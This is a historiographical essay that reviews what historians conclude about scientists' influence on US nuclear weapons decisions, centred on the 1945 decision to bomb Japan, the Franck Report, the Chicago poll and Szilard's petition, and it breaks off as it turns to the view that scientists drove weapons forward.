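# How much scientists influenced nuclear weapons decisions: what historians have concluded

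## The decisions, the advisers and what historians disagree about

Scientists have advised governments about nuclear weapons since August 1939, when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Physicists went on to build the weapons, sit on the committees that discussed what to do with them, run the laboratories that designed new ones, and campaign to limit them. Historians mostly agree about these activities but disagree about their effect. Some find that scientists changed what presidents did, while others find that presidents and their officials had already settled the matter, or had never thought to question it, and that scientists supplied expertise and prestige. Most of the literature is about the United States. Research on Soviet decisions came later, and there is less of it.

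Six decisions, or groups of decisions, carry most of the argument:

- 1939–41, starting the bomb project: Roosevelt went from a small committee on uranium to a serious effort to build an atomic bomb.
- 1945, using the bomb: the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- 1950, the hydrogen bomb: President Harry Truman went ahead with a thermonuclear weapon, then called the Super, which a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer had advised against.
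- 1957–63, the test ban: years of negotiation produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1972, the ABM Treaty: the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles.
- 1983, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI): President Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme that its critics called Star Wars.

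Historians contest even the word "decision". Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman took no part in deciding to use the bomb. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, summarizes the argument as being that the project sustained itself and Truman left nearly everything to subordinates. If so, a scientist who wanted a different outcome in 1945 needed to persuade Secretary of War Henry Stimson or General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, and might have achieved little by meeting the president.

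### How advice reached the people who decided

According to the Nuclear Museum's account of the Einstein letter, the American government had no efficient link with the scientific community in 1939. Roosevelt improvised one by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, with civilian and military members under Lyman Briggs, to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible. During the war, the important link was through science administrators. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, led the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, worked with him. Both were officials who understood scientists but did not work on bomb physics themselves, and Bush could take questions directly to Roosevelt.

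Early in May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, formed the Interim Committee. According to the US Energy Department's history at OSTI, its job was to recommend the proper use of atomic weapons in the war and to develop a position on postwar atomic policy. Three of the eight members (Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the president of MIT) were science administrators. The others were Stimson, his assistant George Harrison, a Navy under secretary, an assistant secretary of state, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. The committee also had a Scientific Panel of four physicists who held leading positions on the project: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this panel as the connection between the project's scientists and the policy makers. A physicist in Chicago or Los Alamos who wanted to reach Stimson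 through official channels had to go through those four men.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for the weapons programme, and a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine civilians, whom the president appointed, to advise it. *A Report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the GAC's remit as "scientific and technical matters" to do with materials, production, research and development. In 1949 the GAC considered whether the country ought to own a particular weapon, a question that fits this remit only on a generous reading. Oppenheimer was the committee's first chairman. The historian Paul Rubinson notes in *Redefining Science* that in this role he often met congressional and military officials but rarely the president.

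The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was much closer to the president. Dwight Eisenhower created it in 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, and made James Killian of MIT his science adviser. *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (Wang, 2007) describes this as a conscious choice between two camps. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, wanted a massive acceleration of thermonuclear weapons, while I. I. Rabi wanted more federal money for basic research and science education. Eisenhower sided with Rabi. PSAC worked on issues ranging from missile defence to pesticides until President Richard Nixon abolished it at the start of his second term.

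The same people served on one body after another. Conant moved from the Interim Committee to the GAC, and Rabi from the GAC to Eisenhower's circle. Lee DuBridge, a GAC member in 1952, was Nixon's science adviser in 1969. In much of this literature, "the scientists" means a small set of well-connected physicists.

Directors of the weapons laboratories had a different kind of standing. They knew what they might be able to build next, and they could tell generals, Congress or the White House without waiting for a committee. Lawrence and Teller, who founded the Livermore laboratory in California in 1952, both worked this way. Teller was still doing so three decades later, when, according to the historian Sarah Bridger, he and a handful of colleagues persuaded Reagan to support space-based defences. Hymans (2016) accepts this point in an otherwise critical passage of his review, *Scientists at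 War*.

These advisers all had official standing and access to secret information, and they gave their advice in private. Other scientists wrote petitions, lobbied and attended international conferences. In June 1945 a group led by James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. After the war, an atomic scientists' movement pressed Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. From 1957, scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed disarmament privately at the Pugwash conferences.

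### Access, influence and ratification

Scientists have access when the people making a decision hear their views. Historians can usually establish access from records such as minutes, diary entries and letters of thanks. Influence is harder to see. Scientists have influence when their advice changes a decision, its timing or its terms. Ratification can look the same, since in both cases scientists recommend something and the government does it. But in ratification, officials have already made the choice or taken it for granted, and the scientists' endorsement adds authority without changing anything.

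A historian needs a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened if one thing had been different, to tell whether scientists influenced a decision or only ratified it. Most historians supply one implicitly, but McGeorge Bundy, himself a former presidential adviser, did so openly. In *Thermonuclear Thucydides*, a review of Bundy's history of nuclear decisions, May describes his technique as reconstructing each decision and then speculating about how it might have gone otherwise.

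It also helps to ask what the advice was supposed to change, because historians who seem to contradict each other are sometimes talking about different things. Advice can bear on whether a government does something at all. Fermi and Rabi aimed at that in October 1949, when they wrote to the AEC to oppose the Super. It can bear on when, as with the disarmament panel that in the autumn of 1952 questioned the timing of the first thermonuclear test. It can bear on the form a policy takes, since a test ban may cover every explosion or, like the treaty of 1963, leave out the underground ones. And it can bear on which options officials consider. The Franck group suggested showing the world the bomb on a barren island. In June 1969 George Rathjens and Jack Ruina sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a proposal to suspend the testing of missiles with multiple warheads. (The texts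 of 1949, 1952 and 1969 are among eleven documents in the later edition of Herken (1992), *Cardinal Choices*.)

A scientist can lose on the first of these and still influence timing or form. Influence through new options is harder to judge. If officials consider a new option, reject it and carry on as before, the scientist has had access and a fair hearing but has not changed the decision.

### From memoirs to archives

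The men who made the decisions wrote the first histories. Stimson defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947 and published a memoir the next year, co-written with the young Bundy. Truman published his memoirs in 1955. Scholars had little to check these accounts against. The AEC's official historians drew on secret files for a first volume in 1962, but James Hershberg recalls in *Passport* (2022) that historians without a security clearance could not see those files.

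Two books from that period are about the scientists themselves. Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, followed the quarrels among the advisers and sorted the advisers into three schools, which the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises. The "control" school put its hopes in international control of atomic energy. The "finite containment" school accepted nuclear weapons as a way to contain the Soviet Union but resisted ever more powerful ones, and the "infinite containment" school believed the arms race would go on until the political conflict behind it ended. Levine, in *Mixing Science with Politics*, calculates that more than half of Gilpin's book deals with the test ban, and Gilpin was writing before the outcome was known. Alice Kimball Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, tells the story of the scientists'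 movement of 1945–47. She knew its members as neighbours and colleagues, having lived at Los Alamos during the war and afterwards helped to edit the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The archives then opened in stages. Stimson's diaries came early, and in 1965 Gar Alperovitz used them to argue that the United States had dropped the bomb mainly to impress the Soviet Union. Martin Sherwin had much more material for *A World Destroyed* (1975): the first batch of declassified AEC documents on the war years and newly available British records. Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, who published a long article the same year, both concluded that officials mainly wanted to end the war, regarded any diplomatic gain as secondary, and had never seriously asked whether to use the bomb. Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, a survey of the literature up to the late 1980s, found that this last conclusion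 had held up through a dozen more years of debate.

A typical paper from these files is *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the Scientific Panel's two-page, top secret advice of 16 June 1945. Historians can use such documents to compare what advisers wrote at the time with what people remembered later, and the comparison has cast doubt on the memoirs. Stimson had suggested that an invasion of Japan might cause a million American casualties. In the 1980s Rufus Miles and Bernstein checked the military planners' own estimates, and Walker reports that the worst cases they found were 20,000 and 46,000 deaths. D. M. Giangreco has since defended the higher range, so the numbers remain in dispute, but historians now argue mainly about the planning papers rather than Stimson's word.

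New documents could also make the history less clear. Truman's diary from the Potsdam conference, published in 1980, and his letters to his wife, published in 1983, contradict each other on why he wanted the bomb and whether he thought he needed it.

Bundy's *Danger and Survival* (1988) is both a participant's account and a work of history. Bundy had co-written Stimson's memoir, worked with Oppenheimer on nuclear advice for the incoming Eisenhower administration, and served as national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He relied on documents and other historians' findings at least as much as on his own memory. He also conceded that Stimson had overstated how far the Truman administration considered alternatives to the bomb, a concession that carries some weight because he had worked with Stimson on the memoir.

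Later books moved away from Hiroshima. Gregg Herken's *Cardinal Choices* follows presidents and their scientific advisers from the Einstein letter to SDI. Hamblin (2010), in *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child*, records that some reviewers thought Herken's book reduced the scientists' role too neatly to speaking truth to power. Zuoyue Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) is a history of PSAC. Bridger's *Scientists at War* (2015) examines how elite scientists understood their responsibilities from the 1950s to the 1980s, and how much influence they had. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews on both sides to study how Western scientists and physicians affected Soviet policy, which earlier writers had mostly guessed at. Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, is the bleakest of these works. Its abstract reports the "consistent defeat"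 of public campaigners, quiet diplomats and government advisers alike.

These historians' findings depend partly on which people and records they studied. Bridger read the papers of elite scientists, and Hymans objects that she therefore cannot say much about the second-tier universities and private institutes, even though she says power was shifting to them. Bundy wrote about heads of government conferring with a few close advisers, the kind of decision he had seen for himself, and May complains that he treated Congress and public opinion as things a president could manage. In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein admits that historians of science are biased towards putting scientists at the centre of the story. This bias is hard to avoid because a physicist's papers are full of the physicist's efforts, and people rarely write down that an adviser made no difference.

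Wellerstein also complains that historians fill gaps in the evidence with whatever would make sense in retrospect. Most assume, for example, that Truman saw the final order for the atomic strikes, but Wellerstein has found no evidence from the time that he did. He adds that later writers repeatedly cite pioneering books of the 1980s and 1990s without checking them against the documents. Small errors do circulate. The Federation of American Scientists essay on Gilpin gives the Franck Report seventy signatories, apparently a confusion with a petition that Szilard organised a few weeks later.

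### The four views

The conclusions that historians have drawn from all this fall roughly into four views:

- Scientists ratified what officials had already decided, and their endorsement mattered mainly as cover.
- Scientists drove the weapons forward, by proposing them, lobbying for them and offering improvements that politicians had not asked for.
- Advice worked when a president wanted it, and the same advice from equally able people failed when he did not.
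- Scientists had their effect from outside, by alarming the public and by persuading colleagues in the other bloc who had the ear of their own government.

Hardly any historian holds one of these views consistently. Bridger thinks that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, was crucial to the test ban treaty of 1963, but also that scientists' power was declining under Nixon and had almost vanished by the time of SDI. Even Rubinson, who thinks scientists were nearly always defeated, accepts that the atomic scientists' lobbying just after the war helped to stop a bill that would have given the military control of atomic energy policy.

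## The view that scientists ratified what officials had already decided

Hiroshima is the strongest case for the ratification view. Many project scientists wrote down their objections in June and July 1945, and historians can trace who received most of these papers and look for a point where the advice might have changed something.

### Bohr's meetings in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had made the first serious attempt to change policy a year earlier. Bohr thought that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help, and that an arms race would follow the war unless the United States told the Soviets about the project early and proposed some form of international control. He approached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and old friend of the president who had learned of the project independently.

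Bernstein (1975) describes what followed in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*. In the spring of 1944 Frankfurter talked to Roosevelt for an hour and a half and came away sure that he had impressed him. Roosevelt said that the bomb "worried him to death" and let Frankfurter pass on, through Bohr, that the president was eager to explore safeguards. Bohr approached Churchill in May, but Churchill rudely rebuffed him. When Bohr met Roosevelt on 26 August, the president seemed to agree with him, and Bohr left the White House believing that he had changed American policy. The next month Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed an agreement rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb so that it could be controlled internationally. They also agreed to have Bohr watched, in case he leaked secrets to the Soviets.

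Historians disagree about whether Bohr ever persuaded Roosevelt. Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt was treating his visitors to his usual "genial deception". Roosevelt had been keeping the Soviets out since 1942, and between the conversations and the agreement he took no step towards Bohr's programme, called for an investigation into how Frankfurter had learned of the project, and moved closer to Britain on atomic energy. Other historians, including James MacGregor Burns and Margaret Gowing, think that he was sincere with Bohr and reversed himself in September. On either account, Bohr had access to Roosevelt and Churchill and could easily have seemed influential in late August 1944, but the policy did not change.

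One conversation fits the ratification view less neatly. Three days after the Hyde Park agreement, Roosevelt asked Bush, his chief scientific adviser, whether the United States should use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a full-scale test at home. Bush believed the idea came from something Bohr had urged about Germany. He replied that the question had many sides and could be left for some time, and Roosevelt agreed. Bush and Conant briefly mentioned a demonstration to Stimson a week later, but Bernstein finds no reliable sign that Roosevelt returned to the subject.

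### What Truman inherited

Sherwin and Bernstein agreed that officials never seriously asked whether to use the bomb, and both traced this to habits of thought formed under Roosevelt. According to Walker's summary of Sherwin, senior officials left for later the question of how to use it. Bernstein notes that in October 1942 Stimson told Groves that his mission was to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and that by 1944 officials were writing comfortably about what would happen after they had used it.

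Truman inherited both this assumption and Roosevelt's advisers. When he became president on 12 April 1945, he did not know that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb. Stimson briefed him properly on 25 April. They discussed the Soviet Union and postwar policy, and assumed that the bomb would be used against Japan. Bernstein thinks Truman would have found it very hard to reconsider the use of the bomb. The project had cost $2 billion, Roosevelt's prestige was enormous, and the one close adviser who may have had doubts, Admiral William Leahy, had spent years predicting that the bomb would not work. Bernstein therefore concludes that the bombing was "not a carefully weighed decision but the implementation of an assumption". Groves later described Truman's decision similarly, as one of "noninterference".

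Officials also had personal reasons not to reopen the matter. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's note of a conversation on 27 March 1945 with the under secretary of war, who asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said that he had heard no such rumours, and that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everybody who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race for the bomb but would not remove the need to go ahead.

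Alperovitz disputes how much this inheritance constrained Truman. Walker reports that Alperovitz, in the 1985 edition of his book, argued that Japan's worsening position left Truman free to change course and that several prominent advisers had told him the bomb was unnecessary. If Alperovitz is right, Truman had a real choice and made it with the Soviet Union in mind. That would weaken Bernstein's account of Truman, but it would do little to show that scientists influenced the decision, since Alperovitz's case rests on advice from people such as Admiral Leahy and General Eisenhower.

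Officials expected the bomb to make the Soviets more willing to give ground, and Bernstein thinks they would probably have reconsidered if they had expected it to make the Soviets less willing. A group of scientists in Chicago was about to tell them to expect exactly that, which gives the ratification view a fair test.

### The meeting of 31 May

Target planning was well under way when the Interim Committee discussed the bomb's use. The summary of the Target Committee (1945) for 10 and 11 May lists officers and scientists, including John von Neumann, meeting in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe attended for one item. J. C. Stearns, who was also there, signed the Franck Report a month later. According to the Nuclear Museum, the group attached great importance to the psychological effect on Japan. By late May its preferred targets were Kyoto, Hiroshima, Niigata and the arsenal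 at Kokura.

Stimson's letters inviting people to join the Interim Committee did not list deciding whether to use the bomb among its duties. On 31 May the members met with Groves, General George Marshall (the army chief of staff) and the four physicists of the Scientific Panel. They discussed what the bomb would do to Japan that ordinary bombing had not already done. Some thought dropping one on an arsenal would make little difference. Oppenheimer expected an explosion equal to 2,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, a brilliant light rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet, and danger to life for at least two-thirds of a mile around. Stimson concluded, with everyone's support, that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should try to make a deep impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible.

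Those two aims conflicted, and Conant offered a way to have both. He suggested a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. This is the clearest contribution any scientist made to the terms of the decision. It is hard to call it influence, however, because the planners already had cities on their list, and Conant gave them a way to describe bombing a city that sounded like bombing a factory.

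The idea of demonstrating the bomb came up over lunch. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* credits Lawrence with suggesting that a demonstration might convince the Japanese to surrender. The objections were that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. Bernstein thinks the conversation may have involved only the people at one table.

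The next day, on Byrnes's recommendation, the committee approved using the bomb on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Byrnes reported this to Truman, and Stimson told him again on 6 June. Byers notes that some historians date Truman's decision to his talk with Byrnes on 1 June, which was before the Franck Report was written.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's reply

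Arthur Compton directed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the Scientific Panel. On 2 June he told his senior staff about the Interim Committee. The Department of Energy says he briefed them on its conclusions, but Byers thinks he left out the one about immediate use. Over the next nine days, a committee of seven led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, wrote a sixteen-page memorandum.

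In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) judged the use of the bomb against Japan by how it would affect a future arms race. They argued that secrecy would not preserve the American lead, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level. Having more bombs than an enemy would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. They concluded that safety depended on an international agreement, which required trust, and that the United States would lose that trust if it secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city.

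The audience for their proposed demonstration was therefore the United Nations, the name then used for the wartime alliance. They did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards if America's allies and its own public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They also argued that even readers who thought international control hopeless should want to delay the start of the arms race for as long as possible, and that the surest way to start it was to prove to everyone that the bomb worked. Finally, they asked that the country's highest political leaders weigh all this, rather than leave it to "military tacticians alone". A military censor later changed that phrase.

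Compton sent his staff's report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering letter, which Byers thinks he wrote to blunt the report's effect. He objected that failing to use the bomb might prolong the war and cost lives, and that without a "military demonstration" the world might never see the need for sacrifices to secure peace. He claimed that the report had not mentioned either point. He was wrong about the first, because Franck and colleagues had written that the loss of confidence abroad might outweigh the saving of American lives. Compton also assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel, of which he was one of four members, would consider the report and respond within days.

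It is uncertain how much attention Stimson himself gave the report. According to von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, he asked the Panel for its view, whereas in Bernstein's account Stimson's assistant passed the proposal on. Nobody suggested a demonstration to Truman.

The Scientific Panel (1945) replied on 16 June. It named two aims, good international relations after the war and saving American lives, and recommended that before using the bomb the United States should tell Britain, Russia, France and China about it and invite ideas for cooperation. It reported that scientists on the project disagreed about a demonstration, and mentioned the Chicago group's fear for future negotiations in only half a sentence. In a passage historians often quote, the four physicists said they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end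 the war and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the Panel answered a different question from the one the Chicago group had raised. Franck and his colleagues wanted to show the bomb to the allies so that a postwar agreement would be possible. The Panel asked whether showing it to the Japanese would make them surrender. A demonstration that didn't bring surrender could still be worth holding to make an agreement possible. The Panel judged the proposal by the officials' main purpose, which was to end the war quickly.

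The four men may also have given the question little thought. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow wrote down what Lawrence had told him, in case Lawrence was later criticised. By Darrow's account, Lawrence said that he favoured a demonstration and had debated it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied on 17 August, after Japan had given in, that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. He remembered Oppenheimer arguing hardest that only the destruction of a city would be convincing. Oppenheimer later described the assignment as "quite slight".

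Bernstein suspects that the Panel might have answered differently if its members had known that the army did not plan to invade Japan until November, or if they had written after the first test on 16 July. In June they did not know how spectacular the explosion would be, and in the betting pool for the test Oppenheimer bet on only 300 tons of TNT. They were also wary of recommending a change of tactics that might lead to American deaths if it failed. But they had their own reasons for endorsing the bomb's use as well. Oppenheimer said afterwards that their two overriding considerations had been American lives and the stability of the postwar world. Conant, Arthur Compton and Teller also thought that using the bomb in combat would help the cause of peace. The ratification view can be right even if the scientists' endorsement was sincere, because sincere advice from people who shared the officials'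 assumptions would have changed just as little.

Atomic Archive records that the Interim Committee sided with the Panel on 21 June. Ralph Bard, the Navy under secretary, changed his mind six days later and asked for a warning to Japan. He was one of the very few members who had not known about the bomb before joining, and Bernstein thinks this left him freer to question what the rest took for granted.

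### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who was then running the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) reports in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that eight section chiefs showed the questions individually to some members of their groups. Each voter chose the option closest to their view and put its number in an envelope. The poll left out the Argonne site and the patent division. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted, 150 people in all.

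| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
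| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books shows how people could use these figures to argue opposite cases. The first three options add up to 87 per cent in favour of some military use, while the second and third alone add up to 72 per cent who wanted a demonstration first. Both totals include the same 108 people, who would accept full use of the bomb, but only after Japan had seen it and had another chance to surrender.

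The wording of the most popular option makes the poll even harder to interpret. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean an explosion over an empty stretch of coast, an attack on a naval base, or the destruction of one city followed by a pause. Someone who voted for it could have held views closer to Franck's or to Groves's, and the ballot doesn't show which. However, only 15 per cent chose the option closest to the Interim Committee's advice.

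When Washington asked for Compton's own opinion on 23 July, he replied that his vote was "with the majority" and that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender. No option had won a majority. Two days later Marshall sent a message giving final approval for the strikes, citing Stimson's authority.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard, who had helped start the project in 1939, spent the spring and summer of 1945 trying to bypass official channels. In March he prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt, and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. According to Byers, the letter lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the president died. Szilard then tried to reach Truman, whose staff sent him to Byrnes. They met at the end of May. Szilard wanted to discuss international control, but he recalled that Byrnes wanted to talk about eastern Europe, where Byrnes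 thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

Szilard next tried a petition. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), the version of 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. Szilard did not submit it, and rewrote it in the hope of attracting more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was milder. It is dated 17 July and carries the names of Szilard and 69 co-signers. Gest, in *Memoir by a signer in Oak Ridge*, quotes its central condition, that the United States should not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

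According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Groves was also looking for something to use against Szilard. In a letter of 4 July, printed as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945), he asked Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, about a past meeting with Szilard.

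The Szilard petition is weaker evidence for the ratification view than people often assume. It shows that Groves could block a document, but Truman never read it, so nobody can say how he would have responded. The Franck Report is stronger evidence because it received some consideration and was rejected.

### Committees and dissent

Leon Sigal, a political scientist, argued that the Interim Committee served to manage dissent among the scientists. A government that wants to go ahead can give doubters an official channel for their views and appoint people it trusts to receive them. Much in the record supports him. Byers notes that those present at the committee's 31 May meeting agreed that the four physicists there should tell their colleagues about the committee. The news encouraged Franck and his colleagues, who wrote in the preamble to their report that they hoped the committee's creation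 meant the government had recognised the problem. They submitted their objections, and the same four senior physicists rejected them. Officials never had to overrule the dissenters themselves, and the dissenters kept working.

Sigal's *Fighting to a Finish* (1988) places this within a wider account of bureaucratic politics. According to Walker, Sigal concluded that Groves and other military commanders made the important choices about targets and timing, and that Groves, anxious to justify the money spent, avoided giving Truman alternatives that might upset the plan. Walker finds this account useful but incomplete because it does not explain why Truman and Stimson did not take control from their subordinates, although they had every right to.

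Stimson had good reasons to want the committee's help with postwar policy, legislation and the announcements that would follow the bombing, and he may not have been thinking about dissent. The committee may have absorbed dissent without anyone planning it.

Primack and von Hippel (1974), two physicists who had watched scientific advisers at work in the 1960s, describe the same pattern in general terms. They argue in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that officials value advisers above all for protection. Advisers can warn officials of technical surprises that an opponent might exploit, and can act as "high priests" whose blessing protects a policy from political attack. When officials promoting a supersonic airliner found that citing scientific authorities no longer worked, they appointed new, more cooperative committees. Officials also tend to choose advisers who share their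 politics, and committees tend towards bland agreement because officials have no time to follow a technical quarrel.

Primack and von Hippel think advisers can do more than ratify decisions officials have already made. They cite PSAC's 1963 report on pesticides as a success. One member, Richard Garwin, had brought Rachel Carson's articles on DDT to a meeting and pressed for an independent study, and Kennedy took an interest. The resulting report contradicted the Department of Agriculture and began to reverse federal policy. But they credit Carson with raising the issue, which the committee took up only after she had brought it to public attention.

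Their account does not fully fit 1945. Legitimation normally needs an audience, and in June 1945 the bomb was secret from Congress and the public, so the Panel's endorsement could reassure only other scientists and the officials themselves. It gave officials more cover after the war than during it. In his 1947 article, Stimson quoted the Panel's finding and implied, falsely in Bernstein's judgement, that the Interim Committee had carefully considered whether to use the bomb.

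### Kyoto, and what Truman understood

Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list is an example of real influence that summer. The old capital, known for its shrines and temples, was the planners' first choice. Stimson took it off the list and went to Truman to keep it off. In his diary for 24 July, he recorded arguing that such a wanton act might leave the Japanese too bitter ever to side with the United States against the Russians, and that Truman had agreed emphatically. Nagasaki was added to the list in Kyoto's place. Without Stimson's intervention, the planners would almost certainly have kept Kyoto as a target.

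Stimson had advantages that none of the Chicago scientists had. As secretary of war, he was the civilian head of the army and could see the president, and he raised the subject repeatedly. He was also asking to change only one city, which left the timetable and the rest of the plan alone. His argument about Russia resembled the Franck group's, in that both warned of resentment that would outlast the war, but his succeeded.

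Wellerstein thinks that the Kyoto conversation also misled Truman. He told Thomas that his reinterpretation grew out of one entry in Truman's Potsdam journal, in which Truman wrote that he and Stimson had agreed on a "purely military" target and not on women and children. Wellerstein takes this as an accurate record of what Truman believed, whereas most historians had taken it as evasion or self-deception. In Ross's summary of the argument, Stimson was determined to save Kyoto and exaggerated the difference between it and Hiroshima, so Truman probably meant it when he announced the bombing of "a military base". The bombing of Nagasaki then surprised him. The next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, and gave the killing of so many people as the reason.

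Walker reports that Bernstein had earlier read the same phrase as a sign of self-delusion and an uneasy conscience. We cannot tell from a private journal which of them is right. But Wellerstein's reading fits the language that Truman's advisers brought him. In early June both Byrnes and Stimson gave him the conclusions of a committee that described its target as a war plant surrounded by houses. If Truman did think that Hiroshima was a base, Conant's description of the target may have been one of the reasons.

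This complicates the ratification view. If the president hardly took part, the discussions among Stimson, his committee and the Panel were nearly the last time any civilian thought about the matter, and what people said there could have counted for more than it would have under an attentive president.

### Could the Panel have kept a demonstration alive?

Herken is among the historians who think that the Panel's advice mattered, and Byers considers the Interim Committee important, perhaps crucial. The case for their view is that Stimson's office wanted an answer when it asked the Panel about a demonstration. Four of the most eminent physicists in the country replied that they could think of no demonstration that would work. An official who favoured one would then have had to contradict them on what looked like a technical point. If the Panel had split, or if Lawrence had put his reported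 doubts in writing, Bard would have had support. So would John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, who on 18 June suggested to Truman and the military chiefs that they warn the emperor about the bomb before using it.

A demonstration was at least possible. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, about 15 kilometres across. They doubt that it would have impressed many people, because its light would have faded to a tenth of its peak within about eight seconds and the explosion would have left nothing to inspect. Bombing one of the forests within 50 kilometres of the city would have left burned and flattened trees over an area some 3 kilometres wide. Bundy suggested that respected neutral observers might instead have attended the July test and reported to the Japanese. A demonstration would not have caused a long delay, because a third bomb was due soon after the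 middle of August and the invasion was not planned to begin until about 1 November.

However, the arguments that defeated a demonstration did not come from the Panel, since people had made them over lunch on 31 May, more than two weeks before it reported. When McCloy made his suggestion with the president in the room, others raised the same objection that the bomb might fail, and nobody there could refute it. Groves had his own reason, which no physicist could have answered. He said in an interview with Freed (1963) that a demonstration would have removed the element of surprise, which he regarded as extremely important. Opponents of a demonstration also did not need to win the argument, because the existing plan would go ahead by default.

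The Panel also recommended that the United States tell its allies, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb before using it. This recommendation best shows how much influence the Panel's advice could have. Bush and Conant had been pressing for something similar since the previous September, but the committee had rejected the idea on 31 May after Groves and Byrnes argued against it. On 21 June, with the Panel now supporting Bush and Conant, the committee reversed itself. Stimson changed his mind too. At the start of July he advised Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb if they were getting on well, and to say that he looked forward to discussing its control. The scientists won over both the committee and the secretary of war in under three weeks, on a subject that officials already regarded as open.

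The advice then reached President Truman, who casually remarked to Stalin at Potsdam on 24 July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or mention controlling it. A recommendation to hold a demonstration would have had to get past the same people, and would also have required them to change the plan for the bombing itself. The Panel could probably have influenced the options Stimson considered by keeping the idea in front of him for a few more weeks, but it is much less likely that this would have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

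## The view that scientists drove the weapons forward

Some historians and former officials conclude that scientists had their clearest influence in starting and protecting weapons programmes, and had much less success in holding them back. The scientists who objected in 1945 were trying to change a plan that would go ahead if nobody did anything. A new weapon, however, doesn't get built until someone persuades people to pay for it, so a scientist who proposes one has a better claim to have caused it.

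### Zuckerman and York on where weapons come from

Solly Zuckerman and Herbert York made this argument after long careers in government. According to a 1982 news report in Papers Past, Zuckerman, originally an anatomist, was a chief scientific adviser in Britain from 1960 to 1971, first to defence ministers and then to the whole government. York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory and later ran research and engineering at the Pentagon.

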